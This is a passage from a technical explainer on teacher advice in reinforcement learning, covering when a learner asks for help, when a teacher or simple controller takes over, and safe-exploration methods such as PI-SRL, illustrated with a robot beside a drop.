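# Teacher advice during reinforcement learning: when the learner asks, when the teacher steps in, and who can teach

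## Learning by trial and error, and where a teacher comes in

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program (the learner) tries actions, receives a number measuring how well each one went, and gradually favours the actions that bring high numbers. Nobody shows it the right answer. With teacher advice, a person or another program can also tell the learner what to do, or act in its place, while it is still learning.

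The idea goes back almost to the beginning of AI. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed a program that could learn by being told. In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described this "advice taker" as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. The advice taker was a reasoning program and did not learn by trial and error. Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992) applied advice to a trial-and-error learner. A person watched the learner and supplied an action whenever one seemed necessary; otherwise, the learner chose for itself.

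### A robot beside a drop

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot moves around a floor of forty squares, arranged in four rows of ten. The bottom row runs along the edge of a drop. The robot starts at the left end of that row, and a charging station stands just past the right end. The square the robot occupies is the *state*. The robot's *actions* are moving up, down, left and right. The *reward* is 10 for reaching the station, −100 for going over the edge and 0 for any other move. A fall wrecks the robot, so the bottom of the drop is an *error state*, a damaging state from which the learner cannot continue.

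A *policy* is the rule by which the learner picks an action in each state. To improve its policy, the robot keeps a table of *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action there and following a policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor called the discount. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later. Forty squares with four moves each make 160 Q-values, which all start at zero in the simplest set-up.

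With every entry at zero, the robot has no reason to prefer one move to another, so it has to *explore* by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. A common method is to take the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one on, for example, one step in ten. On an edge square, one in four random moves goes over the edge, so the risk is 2.5% per step, or about 22% over ten steps along the edge.

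Before the first fall, the table gives the robot no reason to avoid stepping off the edge. The entry for "down" on an edge square is zero, the same as for a useless but harmless move, and only a fall can lower it. The robot also has to learn this separately for each edge square, because a fall from the third square changes that square's entry and leaves the fourth at zero. A learner that uses a neural network instead of a table may apply what it learned on one square to the next, but it still has to fall once first. Even when every edge entry is strongly negative, the robot still takes one step in ten at random and will occasionally step off the edge.

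García and Fernández (2015) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. In a dangerous environment, it therefore cannot avoid all such states without some outside knowledge. A robot that stopped exploring would settle for whatever it happened to find first. The standard proof that Q-learning, the method worked through below, reaches the best policy assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including stepping off the edge.

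Failures during learning matter a great deal for a machine in the physical world, but not much in a simulator, which can be reset after a fall. García and Fernández give the example of a helicopter learning to hover, which may crash constantly if it explores at random.

### The loop with a teacher in it

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, illustrate outside knowledge with poisonous berries. A person can find out that the berries are poisonous by eating some and falling ill, or a friend can say so beforehand. A teacher is the friend. Adding one to the robot's routine changes a single step of it, the second:

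1. The learner observes the state.
2. The learner asks for help, or the teacher interrupts, or neither happens.
3. An action goes to the wheels: the teacher's if there is one, otherwise the learner's own.
4. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
5. The learner updates the Q-value of the action.

García and Fernández explain that the learner usually carries out the advised action as if it had selected the action itself. They add that outside grid worlds, teacher and learner may not see the same state, since a robot's camera and a person's eyes pick up different things. Bignold and colleagues also allow the teacher to change the environment directly, which on the grid would mean moving the robot to a better square.

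Step 5 is where the learning happens. In Q-learning, for which Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the standard formula, the learner moves the old Q-value part of the way towards a fresh estimate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old value)

Suppose the robot stands on the ninth edge square and the teacher advises "right". The table holds a value of 2 for that move. The move earns a reward of 0 and brings the robot to the tenth square, where the best available Q-value is 10 because the station is one move away. With a discount of 0.9, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 7 more than the old value. With a learning rate of 0.5, the learner closes half of that gap, so the updated value is 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5. If the tenth square's value stays the same, repeating the move raises the value to 7.25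 and then to 8.125, approaching 9.

The formula has no term for who chose the action. The advised move gained value because of where it led, not because the teacher approved of it. If the advice had led to a square whose best value was zero, the same arithmetic would have lowered the entry from 2 to 1. A teacher used this way picks which experiences the learner has, but the rewards determine how the learner values its actions. Bad advice therefore does some harm when the learner follows it, but its influence then tends to fade.

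Without a teacher, the robot has to fall to learn about the edge. By the formula, one fall changes the entry for "down" from 0 to −50, since the reward is −100 and there is no next state. If a teacher prevents every fall, this update never happens and the entry stays at 0. The robot is undamaged, but its table doesn't show that moving down is dangerous. Designers therefore also have to decide what the learner should record when someone stops it.

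### Who starts the exchange, and who the teacher is

García and Fernández divide the methods by who starts the exchange. In one group, the learner tracks its own confidence and asks for advice when confidence is low. In Clouse's 1997 work, for example, nearly equal Q-values could signal low confidence. In the other group, the teacher decides when to speak or act. The strongest form of this is a *takeover*, in which the teacher's action replaces the learner's.

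The two branches differ in who has to notice trouble. A learner that asks for advice needs a signal it can compute from its own state, and it will run into danger without asking if that signal misses the danger. Teacher-initiated advice needs no such signal in the learner, but somebody has to watch. García and Fernández observed that constant watching may be impractical, and that the human teachers in the systems they reviewed relied on intuition, with no rule for the best moment to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that people still step in when a robot's exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive", and that in most systems the operator has to monitor the robot, choose the moment and produce the correction. The paper proposes giving those jobs to a second trained agent and keeping the human as a backup.

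The division is not perfectly clean. García and Fernández keep a third group for methods in which neither side clearly leads. In one of them, by Rosenstein and Barto, the robot executes a weighted average of two actions:

action = k × learner's action + (1 − k) × teacher's action

If the learner would steer 10 degrees towards the drop and the teacher would steer 30 degrees away from it, the robot steers 10 degrees away when k = 0.5. The learner has full control when k = 1, and the teacher has full control when k = 0. Either of them can change k, so the same formula covers the learner asking for help and the teacher stepping in.

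García and Fernández define teacher advising broadly, so that the teacher can be "any external entity" whose input the agent could use to make decisions and alter its exploration. They credit the definition to earlier work by Pradyot and Ravindran, but Najar and Chetouani quote nearly the same words from those two as a definition of the advice, without mentioning the entity that gives it. Either way, almost any outside helper qualifies, including a trained operator, a bystander, a ten-line program that backs away from edges, or another agent that has already learned the task. García and Fernández say explicitly that the teacher need not be an expert, so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee good advice. The program that backs away from edges may be excellent at keeping the agent on the floor but no help in finding the station.

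### What counts as advice

The simplest advice is a single action, such as "move up". Some teachers offer a set of actions and let the learner choose among them, or give a whole sequence for the learner to replay internally. Advice can also be a rule, such as "on the bottom row, never move down", which covers ten squares. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, built a Q-learner that accepted advice from an observer at any time during training, and García and Fernández report that the observer typed it as if-then rules. They also describe a rule from keepaway, a simulated football exercise, under which a player with the ball should hold it while the nearest opponent is at least eight metres away. The learner interprets this to mean that holding has a high Q-value in those states.

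Advice can also be a reward. In a system by Thomaz and Breazeal that García and Fernández describe, a person scored each of the learner's steps between −1 and 1. Less commonly, the adviser rates a place. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), an adviser can say that a grid cell with a hole in it is "likely not beneficial", and the learner then changes the probability of the moves that lead there from neighbouring cells.

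For a robot near a drop, the important difference among these forms is timing. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that a teacher limited to feedback can only criticize an action after it happens, whereas advice given beforehand can prevent it. If a robot gets a score of −1 for rolling over the edge, it has already fallen. Action advice and takeover can both come in time, so they are the main forms to consider when damage is a concern.

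Timing also separates advice from two better-known ways of using human knowledge. One is *demonstration*, in which a teacher performs the task and the learner works from recordings. *CueLearner* (2025) lists initial demonstrations and action advice for specific states as separate ways for a teacher to help. Recordings are safe to learn from because the learner can study them without moving. But the robot eventually reaches a square that no recording covers, and García and Fernández suggest that one answer is to have a teacher who is still available. The distinction between demonstration and advice is less clear when the teacher takes over, because the teacher then performs part of the task. Najar and Chetouani restrict advice to signals that a teacher can give "without executing the task", which would exclude takeover, though García and Fernández's broader definition includes it.

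The other is the *reward model* trained on human preferences, which is widely used in training chatbots. People compare examples of behaviour, a model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards. The learner can consult this model at every step of training, but it only receives a score for something it has already done. *The Actor-Advisor* therefore groups learning from human preferences with feedback.

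Advice fixed in advance can also cause problems. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a seemingly harmless rule in a climbing task, that the learner should go up when on a ladder, by raising the Q-value of going up. The learner began climbing down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in that loop. In a separate block-stacking task, a learner that requested advice when it was uncertain earned higher rewards and learned more steadily than one without advice. Because the tasks differed, these results are not a controlled comparison of fixed rules with requested advice. However, the ladder result shows that advice written directly into the Q-values can mislead a learner in a way that an advised action, judged by its actual reward, would not.

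### Faster, or safer

Researchers have promised two benefits from advice, which are easy to confuse. The first is faster learning. Maclin and Shavlik wanted to reduce the large number of training episodes that reinforcement learning requires, and Bignold and colleagues define the outside source's purpose as helping the agent reach its goal faster. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) also names faster learning as the possible benefit. The second benefit is *training-time safety*, which means less damage during learning, regardless of how the final policy behaves.

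García and Fernández connect the two. A teacher who points the learner towards promising regions reduces the number of trials it needs, and in a dangerous place fewer trials mean fewer chances of disaster. A teacher can also supply a safe action at the critical moment, if someone notices the moment early enough. The first effect is indirect, and the grid shows how it can fail. One teacher always advises the shortest route, ten moves right along the edge. The robot soon learns a good path, but every random move on the way carries the one-in-four chance of a fall. Another teacher sends it up two rows first and down again at the end. That route takes four extra moves, and the robot may take longer to discover the short one, but for most of the trip no single random move can destroy it. A chart of reward for the finished policy would favour the first teacher, and only a count of falls during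 training would show how dangerous the lessons were. García and Fernández say that some of the methods in their survey were not designed for safety, so a good result for one of those may show only that it speeds up learning.

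## Asking when unsure which action is best

A Q-learner can use its own Q-values to judge when to ask for help. Clouse used them in a method known as "ask for help" in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a 1996 University of Massachusetts dissertation that later papers date to 1997. According to *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (Kolb, Lang and colleagues, 2019), the learner has one extra action, asking a trainer for help, and the trainer then chooses the learner's move. The robot beside the drop could therefore choose up, down, left, right or "ask".

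García and Fernández describe Clouse's two strategies for deciding when the learner should ask the teacher. Under the *uniform* strategy, the learner spreads its requests evenly over training, and the designer sets the percentage of steps on which it asks. At 10%, the robot asks about once every ten steps, whether it is in the middle of the floor or at the edge, and however long it has trained. Under the *uncertainty* strategy, the learner compares the highest and lowest Q-values in its current state and asks when they are close together.

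Suppose the four moves have values of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The highest and lowest differ by 0.3, so the robot asks. If the last value drops to 4.2, the difference grows to 0.8 and the robot acts without asking. The idea is that a learner has little basis for choosing when every action looks about equally good.

This works well at the start of training. Every entry in the table is zero, so the gap is zero in every state and the robot asks on its first visit to each square, including those beside the drop. It keeps asking in a square until one of that square's entries changes.

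### Where the gap misleads

The rule is unreliable in mazes. García and Fernández point out that a maze's states are so well connected that the true Q-values of the different moves are nearly the same, so a small gap between them doesn't show that the learner is ignorant.

The robot's floor has the same property if the discount is 0.99 instead of the 0.9 used earlier. On a square two moves from the station, the best move is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. A move in the wrong direction adds two steps, one out and one back, so it is worth 9.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 9.7. The gap is about 0.2, and slightly smaller on squares farther away. With a threshold of 0.5, even a robot that has learned the task perfectly never stops asking on the thirty squares above the bottom row. A threshold of 0.15 would end most of these questions. But to pick that number, the designer has to know before any learning roughly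 how far apart the true values are, and the number changes with the size of the rewards.

Comparing the highest value with the lowest also misses ties for the highest value. Suppose the robot falls once from an edge square and a replacement robot starts with its table. The entry for "down" is now −50, and the other three may still be zero. The gap of 50 stops the new robot from asking on that square, although the table doesn't show which of the other three moves leads to the station.

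The more dangerous failure is a large gap between wrong values. In the earlier example, one piece of advice on the ninth edge square raised the value of "right" to 5.5. If the other entries are still zero, the gap is 5.5 and the robot no longer asks there, even though it has never tried "down" and its random exploration can still pick that move. A neural network can do worse, because on the upper rows moving down often brings the robot closer to the station, and the network may generalize this to the bottom row. If it values "down" at 6 and "up" at 4 on an edge square, the gap is at least 2, so the robot drives off the edge without asking. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the learner knows the answer or has generalized badly.

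These two failures have very different costs. Needless questions waste the teacher's time, and a missing one can destroy the robot.

### Asking when several estimates disagree

A single Q-value doesn't show how much experience it is based on. Learners that use neural networks can recover some of that information by estimating the same value several times and measuring how much the estimates differ.

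*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) introduces Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), in which the learner asks for advice when its *epistemic* uncertainty about a state is high. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, so more experience reduces it. A robot that has driven two equally short routes to the station many times still has no reason to prefer one, but it has little epistemic uncertainty about either.

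Da Silva and colleagues estimate the learner's uncertainty with minor changes to a standard value-learning method. One way that takes little extra computation is to give a single network several output heads, each of which starts from different random weights and produces its own Q-values. Training makes these Q-values more similar in states the learner visits often, while in rarely visited states they keep more of their initial differences.

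Suppose five heads estimate the value of "right" in one state as 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0. The average is 5.0 and the estimates barely differ, so the robot acts alone. It does so even if every other move is also worth about 5, when Clouse's rule would have had it ask. In another state the heads give 9, 1, 6, −2 and 11. The average is again 5, but the variance is 23.6, so the robot asks. If every other move averages 2, the gap is 3, and the robot would not have asked under Clouse's rule.

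RCMP adds a limit on advice. The learner estimates its uncertainty in each state and asks if the uncertainty is high and some advice is left. Otherwise it chooses for itself. In 2020, Da Silva and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld and in the Atari game Pong, where it did better than a learner without advice and a learner that received advice in random states. It also did better than Importance Advising, in which the teacher decides when to advise based on how much the choice of action matters. The comparison with random states is the closest to Clouse's choice between uniform and uncertain asking, and it favoured asking when uncertain. However, Da Silva and colleagues aimed to reduce the experience needed for learning, so their result is about performance and doesn't show whether the learner does less damage while it learns.

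Nuttall (2022) observed that researchers commonly measured uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble, a group of models that estimate the same thing, and had done little to compare it with other measures. Nuttall's thesis compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and with variance networks, which output an estimate of their own variance.

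No measure of disagreement will always detect the robot's wrong belief that "down" is good. Heads that learned from the same experience on the upper rows can agree on the same mistake on the bottom row.

These rules are also hard to compare, because different uncertainty measures lead to different numbers of questions, and a learner that asks more gets more help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which studied several such measures, therefore evaluated an agent's performance as a function of its ask-for-help percentage, the share of steps on which it asks. The study left any penalty for asking out of the agent's reward, on the grounds that the burden of asking varies too much between people, systems and applications.

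### Saving the questions for the worst states

With a threshold, the designer must decide how much uncertainty is too much. The designer can instead fix the number of questions and have the learner ask them where it is most uncertain. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called Relational Active Advice Elicitation (RAEL). "Relational" means that the learner describes a state by its objects and the relations between them, such as "left of the ladder", instead of by pixels.

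After each round of training, the learner plays some evaluation episodes and computes the *entropy* of its policy in every state it visited:

entropy = −Σ (probability of action × log of that probability)

With four moves at 25% each, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four moves. With one move at 97% and the others at 1% each, it is 0.17. The learner asks a human expert about the state with the highest entropy, which uses one question from its budget. The budget was 3 questions for a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, and 5 for simplified Seaquest and for a block-stacking task. Unlike Clouse's learner in a maze, this learner can't keep asking forever, but it may still waste a question on choosing between equally good moves.

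The learner asks so few questions that each answer has to cover many states. The expert names one or more preferred actions and can also mark which facts about the state matter. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that runs out of oxygen. In one difficult state, the oxygen was low, two divers were in view and the submarine faced left. The expert advised moving up and marked only the low oxygen as relevant. The learner stores this as a rule and, with a set probability, follows it in any state where oxygen is low, wherever the divers are.

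Marking the relevant facts made a large difference in one of the two games. After 300,000 training steps, the average return in Seaquest was 110 with the marked facts and 40 without them, compared with 55 and 51 in Kangaroo. The researchers also measured what share of the rules on a reference list the finished policy obeyed. In Seaquest, it obeyed 21% without advice, 44% with advised actions alone and 75% with the relevant facts as well. GPT-5 wrote the rules, so these percentages measure agreement with a language model's description of good play. The researchers had also removed the missiles from Seaquest and the thrown coconuts from Kangaroo, which eliminated much of the danger.

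RAEL's main drawback for a learner in danger is that it asks the expert only after the episode. The expert has time to think, but the answer can help only in later episodes. Whenever the learner takes the advised action, the method also raises that action's Q-value slightly above those of the other actions. The learner would therefore take longer to unlearn bad advice than under the ordinary update, which depends only on the reward.

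### Asking only when the answer could change the action

A learner can be very uncertain and still gain nothing by asking. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) point out in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* that a new state may need no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action, while in a familiar state a small doubt can change the choice. Suppose the robot's five heads give "right" values from 2 to 9 in some corner of the floor, but all five rank it first. If the teacher answers "right", the robot does what it would have done anyway, so the question was wasted.

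By this reasoning, a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the learner's action justifies the teacher's effort in replying. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) listed how to estimate the value of asking among the field's open problems. They expected it to depend on the learner's performance and uncertainty, the quality of the teacher's advice and the effort needed to give it.

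Kolb and colleagues had already let a learner work out the trade-off by itself, though it learned by imitating an expert rather than from rewards. Their learner moves through BabyAI, a small grid world with written instructions such as "go to the purple ball". A second network, the guide, can send it one of nine short messages at each step. The learner controls a gate that lets the message in, and in the simplest task each opening adds 0.3 to the error that training tries to reduce. Opening the gate therefore lowers the total error only when the message cuts the imitation error by more than 0.3.

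At first the learner kept the gate open all the time. From about the tenth pass through training, it began to close the gate, and its success rate dipped for a while. By the fiftieth pass, it was choosing alone in roughly 80% of cases. It soon stopped asking when the right move was to go forward, but kept asking for longer when it had to turn left or right. The remaining requests came in harder situations, where guidance also reduced the error most. In many runs, the trained learner eventually did worse when the experimenters forced the gate open. Kolb and colleagues suggest that the extra message interfered with a policy that had adapted to working without it.

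The method of Shihab and colleagues calculates the value of a reply explicitly, before paying for it. The adviser is a language model, and each call has a price. At each step:

1. The learner proposes its own action and estimates a range of plausible values for every action.
2. A prediction model, trained during the run, estimates how likely each reply is, including a reply that the program cannot read as an action.
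3. For each possible reply, the program works out what the learner would actually do after receiving it, which may be to reject it.
4. The program averages the values of those decisions, weighted by the likelihood of each reply, and subtracts the value of acting without a new reply. The difference is the predicted gain.
5. The learner asks only if the predicted gain, minus a margin for error, is at least the price, and some budget remains.
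6. If a reply arrives, the learner executes the advised action only if it passes a separate test.

Suppose the robot's exploration has selected "up", which the robot values at 4, while it values "right" at 5. The prediction model gives a 60% chance that the adviser will answer "right", a 30% chance of "up" and a 10% chance of something unreadable. Asking therefore leads to an average value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, a predicted gain of 0.6. Subtracting a margin of 0.2 leaves 0.4, which is more than a penalty of 0.3 for asking, so the robot asks. If exploration had selected "right" instead, no likely reply would improve on it. The predicted gain would be zero, and the robot would not ask if there were any penalty for asking.

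The test in step 6 uses the value ranges. Advice passes if

lowest plausible value of the advised action ≥ highest plausible value of any action − tolerance

and if its estimated value is at least that of the learner's own choice. Suppose the range for "right" is 4.6 to 5.0, no other range goes above 5.0 and the tolerance is 0.5. The advice passes, because 4.6 is more than 4.5. If the range for "right" were 3 to 7, it would fail, because 3 is far below 6.5. As long as the ranges are correct, an action that passes can be worse than the best one by at most the tolerance. Early in learning the ranges are wide, so the test rejects a great deal.

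Shihab and colleagues tried the method on two BabyAI tasks, with two language models from the Qwen2.5 family as advisers. These had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Each result is an average over 20 runs of 60 episodes. With the smaller adviser, the returns and total calls were:

| When the learner asks | GoToObj return | Calls | GoToLocal return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
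| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At nearly every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the predicted gain covers the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Constant advice was worse than none on both tasks, because the adviser's mediocre actions kept overriding a policy that was improving. Asking when uncertain scored slightly below never asking, though within the margin of error. On GoToObj, the new method beat the learner without advice by 0.029, with a 95% margin of 0.016, while making about 2% as many calls as constant asking. The larger adviser gave almost the same result. On GoToLocal, the method gained nothing, but it did not detect this and still made 59 calls.

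To test whether the method's timing mattered, or only its number of calls, the researchers gave other learners the same number of calls, placed either at random or at the start of training. The method beat random placement only on GoToObj with the smaller adviser, and the researchers could not distinguish it from early placement in any case. A designer who knew the right number of calls could therefore have skipped the calculation and made them all at the start. The method's advantage over a learner without advice also faded in a longer run, to 0.016 ± 0.022 by episode 500. In an artificial task where the researchers could compute the exact value of each question, the method captured 47% of the improvement available from perfect advice, with 0.12 questions per episode. That result depended on knowing the exact values, which a real learner can only estimate.

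The error margin has a similar weakness. The mathematical guarantee required a margin of 2.14, which was so large that the learner never asked for advice. The good results came from a margin of about 0.002 on GoToObj, which the guarantee does not cover. To set that smaller margin, the researchers copied the simulator's state and ran it forward with and without the advice, which nobody can do with a physical robot.

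When the researchers deliberately corrupted some replies, a learner without the execution test carried out every corrupted one, while a learner with the test carried out about 47%. But the test also rejected about a third of the correct advice. When half the replies were corrupted, learners scored slightly higher without the test. In a separate check on a small artificial model, a rule based only on whether the estimates agreed accepted every wrong reply, while the test based on value ranges accepted 18%.

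Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the method checks advice against the learner's own values. On the edge square where the network wrongly rates "down" above "up", suppose the range for "down" is 5.8 to 6.2 and the range for "up" is 3.8 to 4.2. The robot predicts no gain from hearing "up", so it doesn't ask. If the adviser suggested "up" anyway, the test would reject the advice that could save the robot, because 3.8 is less than 5.7. To catch this mistake, the robot needs a signal that doesn't come from its values, such as how far the square is from any it has already experienced.

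## Asking in unfamiliar states, with a simple controller as teacher

A learner can detect that it has never been in or near a state, even if its Q-values there are badly wrong. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact in a learning algorithm they had first published in 2012. They treat a state as risky when it is unfamiliar, meaning too far from anything the learner has experienced, because a learner that doesn't know what to do may do something damaging.

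In an earlier method by Geibel and Wysotzki, the learner estimates risk as the probability that it will end up in an error state. It has to reach error states many times before the estimate is useful, whereas measuring distance requires no failures.

Many unfamiliar states are harmless, so a learner that asks in all of them asks more often than it needs to. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the teacher might have to answer every few seconds for hours. They therefore use a simple controller as the teacher, a program that is reasonably safe but far from optimal.

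The 2012 algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), makes three assumptions about the controller. The first is that it can demonstrate the task safely. The second is that its advice in unfamiliar states makes damage less likely and leads the learner back to familiar states, or is at least safer than acting at random. The third is that its performance is far from optimal, because otherwise the learner would have little to learn.

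Such a controller is often easy to write. For the robot beside the drop, it could be a short program that keeps well away from the edge and takes a longer route to the charging station. A program that only backs away from edges would not qualify, because it can't demonstrate the task.

### Known and unknown states

PI-SRL keeps a memory of *cases* instead of a table of Q-values. Each case consists of a state, an action and an estimate of the total future reward from that state. When the learner enters a state, it looks up the nearest case. If that case is within a threshold distance, the state is *known* and the learner uses the case's action. Otherwise the state is *unknown* and the controller acts.

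Suppose a state is a single number, such as the robot's position along a track in metres, and the memory holds one case at 2.0. With a threshold of 0.5, position 2.3 is known because it is 0.3 away, and position 2.7 is unknown because it is 0.7 away. If the controller acts at 2.7 and the learner stores that as a new case, every position from 2.2 to 3.2 is then known.

Most states consist of several numbers, so PI-SRL uses the straight-line distance between states, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Differences of 0.4 in two numbers give a distance of √(0.16 + 0.16), or about 0.57. This distance is larger than the threshold, so the state is unknown, even though neither difference alone is larger than the threshold.

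García and Fernández set the threshold to the average distance between consecutive states while the controller runs. If the threshold is too large, the learner treats unfamiliar states as known and acts alone when it should ask.

The method assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions in them have similar effects. Both assumptions can fail near a drop, where the same push forward is fatal at the edge but harmless ten centimetres back. Researchers have also used distances between states to prove guarantees, which a later section covers.

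### Copying the controller

PI-SRL starts with an empty memory and first learns to copy the controller. In a known state, the learner repeats the nearest case's action. In an unknown state, the controller acts, and the learner stores the state and action as a new case. If the memory exceeds a fixed limit, the learner deletes the cases it has used least. The controller takes every step at first, but in a simulated parking task, the learner was taking nearly every step from memory after 40 to 50 trials.

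A learner can still crash continually when it copies from a long recording of everything the controller does. García and Fernández found this in an informal test with a simulated helicopter that had to hover in the wind. They stored 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, and the learner copied the nearest case.

They attribute the crashes to small errors that add up. The nearest case never matches the current state exactly, so the copied action is slightly wrong and the helicopter drifts. Eventually it drifts so far from the recorded flights that even the nearest case is a poor guide. In PI-SRL's copying phase, the learner flies the helicopter itself, so it drifts during this phase. The controller takes over wherever the drift leads to an unknown state, so the memory also includes its corrections. With a limit of 49,735 cases, less than a tenth as many, the copy hovered without crashing.

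Recording everything worked about as well as PI-SRL's copying phase in the parking task and in a business simulation, but in a pole-balancing task the pole usually tipped over or the cart left the track. In the helicopter task, the copied policy performed somewhat worse than the controller, with an average return of −85,130 per episode compared with −78,036.

### Improving on the controller

The learner next runs the copied policy to estimate the value of each case, and then begins to explore. In each episode:

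1. In a known state, the learner takes the nearest case's action with a small random change.
2. In an unknown state, the controller acts and stays in control until the learner reaches a known state.
3. After the episode, the learner compares the total reward with the best total so far. It updates its memory only if the new total is better or falls short by less than 5%.
4. If the episode was good enough, the learner adds the unknown states to its memory with the controller's actions. It also replaces the stored action in a known state if the random change turned out to be an improvement.

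The random change comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose width is σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter. If the stored action is to steer 10 degrees left and σ is 1 degree, the learner steers between 8 and 12 degrees left about 95% of the time. A larger σ lets the learner discover actions further from the stored one, but also makes it more likely to reach distant unknown states and be damaged there.

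In step 4, the learner tests for an improvement by comparing a fresh estimate of the state's value with the old value, much as Q-learning does for an action's value. If the old value is 5 and the fresh estimate is 6.4, the learner stores the changed action and raises the state's value. If the fresh estimate is 4.6, it changes nothing, whereas Q-learning would lower the value.

The learner therefore ignores bad outcomes. An action that turns out worse than expected does not change the memory, and an episode that ends in a crash usually scores too low to affect it. García and Fernández describe this updating as risk-seeking. Since the memory does not mark any state as dangerous, the learner protects itself by staying close to actions that have worked and handing over to the controller in unfamiliar states.

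### Four experiments

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulations. A car had to park without hitting a wall or an obstacle, a moving cart had to balance a pole, and the helicopter had to hover. In the fourth, the business simulator SIMBA, a company competed with five hand-coded rivals and went bankrupt if it lost more than 10% of its net assets. García and Fernández raised σ in steps. Its scale depends on the task because it is measured in the same units as the actions.

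| Task | Largest σ reported without failures | σ with the highest return | Failures at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 78.8 on average in 500 trials |
| Pole balancing | None reported | 0.00009 | 243 in 12,000 trials |
| Helicopter hovering | 0.0009 | 0.009 | A low number in 5,000 episodes |
| Business management | 9 | 90 | A low number in 100 episodes |

In all four tasks, raising σ ten times further increased the failures and did not improve the return.

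The parking controller took the long way around the obstacle and averaged a return of 4.75 per trial. With σ at 0.0009, the car hit nothing and did only slightly better than the policy it had copied. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route close to the obstacle, then an even shorter one around the other side. Its return rose to about 6.1 per trial, but it hit something in about 16% of trials.

The trade-off was better in the helicopter task. With σ at 0.0009, the helicopter never crashed and averaged about −36,000 per episode, less than half the controller's loss. García and Fernández still considered this weak, because a σ of 0.009 improved the average to about −15,000, though with some crashes.

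The tasks differ partly because of where the best behaviour lies. A well-balanced pole is upright on a cart near the middle of its track, far from the failure limits. As the learner improved, its known states moved away from those limits. It failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000, so its failure rate fell by more than half. The car, by contrast, had to move closer to the obstacle to improve. García and Fernández conclude that if the known states border directly on error states, exploration will often enter the error states. The robot on the bottom row of its floor is in this position.

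Setting σ to zero doesn't guarantee safety either. After the parking learner had copied its controller, the experimenters tripled the random error in the car's steering. A policy that had never hit anything collided repeatedly, even with no exploration, because the steering errors pushed the car into unfamiliar states.

PI-SRL compared well with two earlier methods. The method that won the helicopter event in a 2009 competition evolved neural networks from several safe controllers. It earned a slightly higher total return than PI-SRL but crashed significantly more often. Geibel and Wysotzki's method took about 3,000 helicopter episodes to learn which states were risky, and in the business simulation it encountered too few bankruptcies to learn this.

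Choosing σ remains a problem. García and Fernández recommend starting at 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. A designer who follows this advice may find the safe limit only by exceeding it. In their 2019 paper, they acknowledge that experiments to tune the settings can cause the failures the settings are meant to prevent.

### Calling the controller earlier

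According to the 2019 paper, the threshold can also trigger the controller too late. A helicopter may cross from a known state into an unknown one when it is already about to hit the ground. The controller then takes over, but no action can prevent the crash. Late detection also affects other kinds of advice, as discussed in a later section.

García and Fernández therefore replaced the sudden handover with a gradual one, in an algorithm called Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning (PR-SRL). As the distance to the nearest case grows, so does the probability that the controller acts. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, and a setting called k determines how steep the curve is. In its basic form, the curve is

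probability that the controller acts = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^x), where x = (k / threshold) × (distance − threshold)

In the example with a case at 2.0 and a threshold of 0.5, let k be 6. At 2.3, x is −2.4 and the controller acts with probability of about 8%, whereas under PI-SRL it would not act. At 2.7, x is 2.4 and the probability is about 92%. The other 8% of the time, the learner explores in a state it doesn't know, which is more dangerous than anything PI-SRL would allow there.

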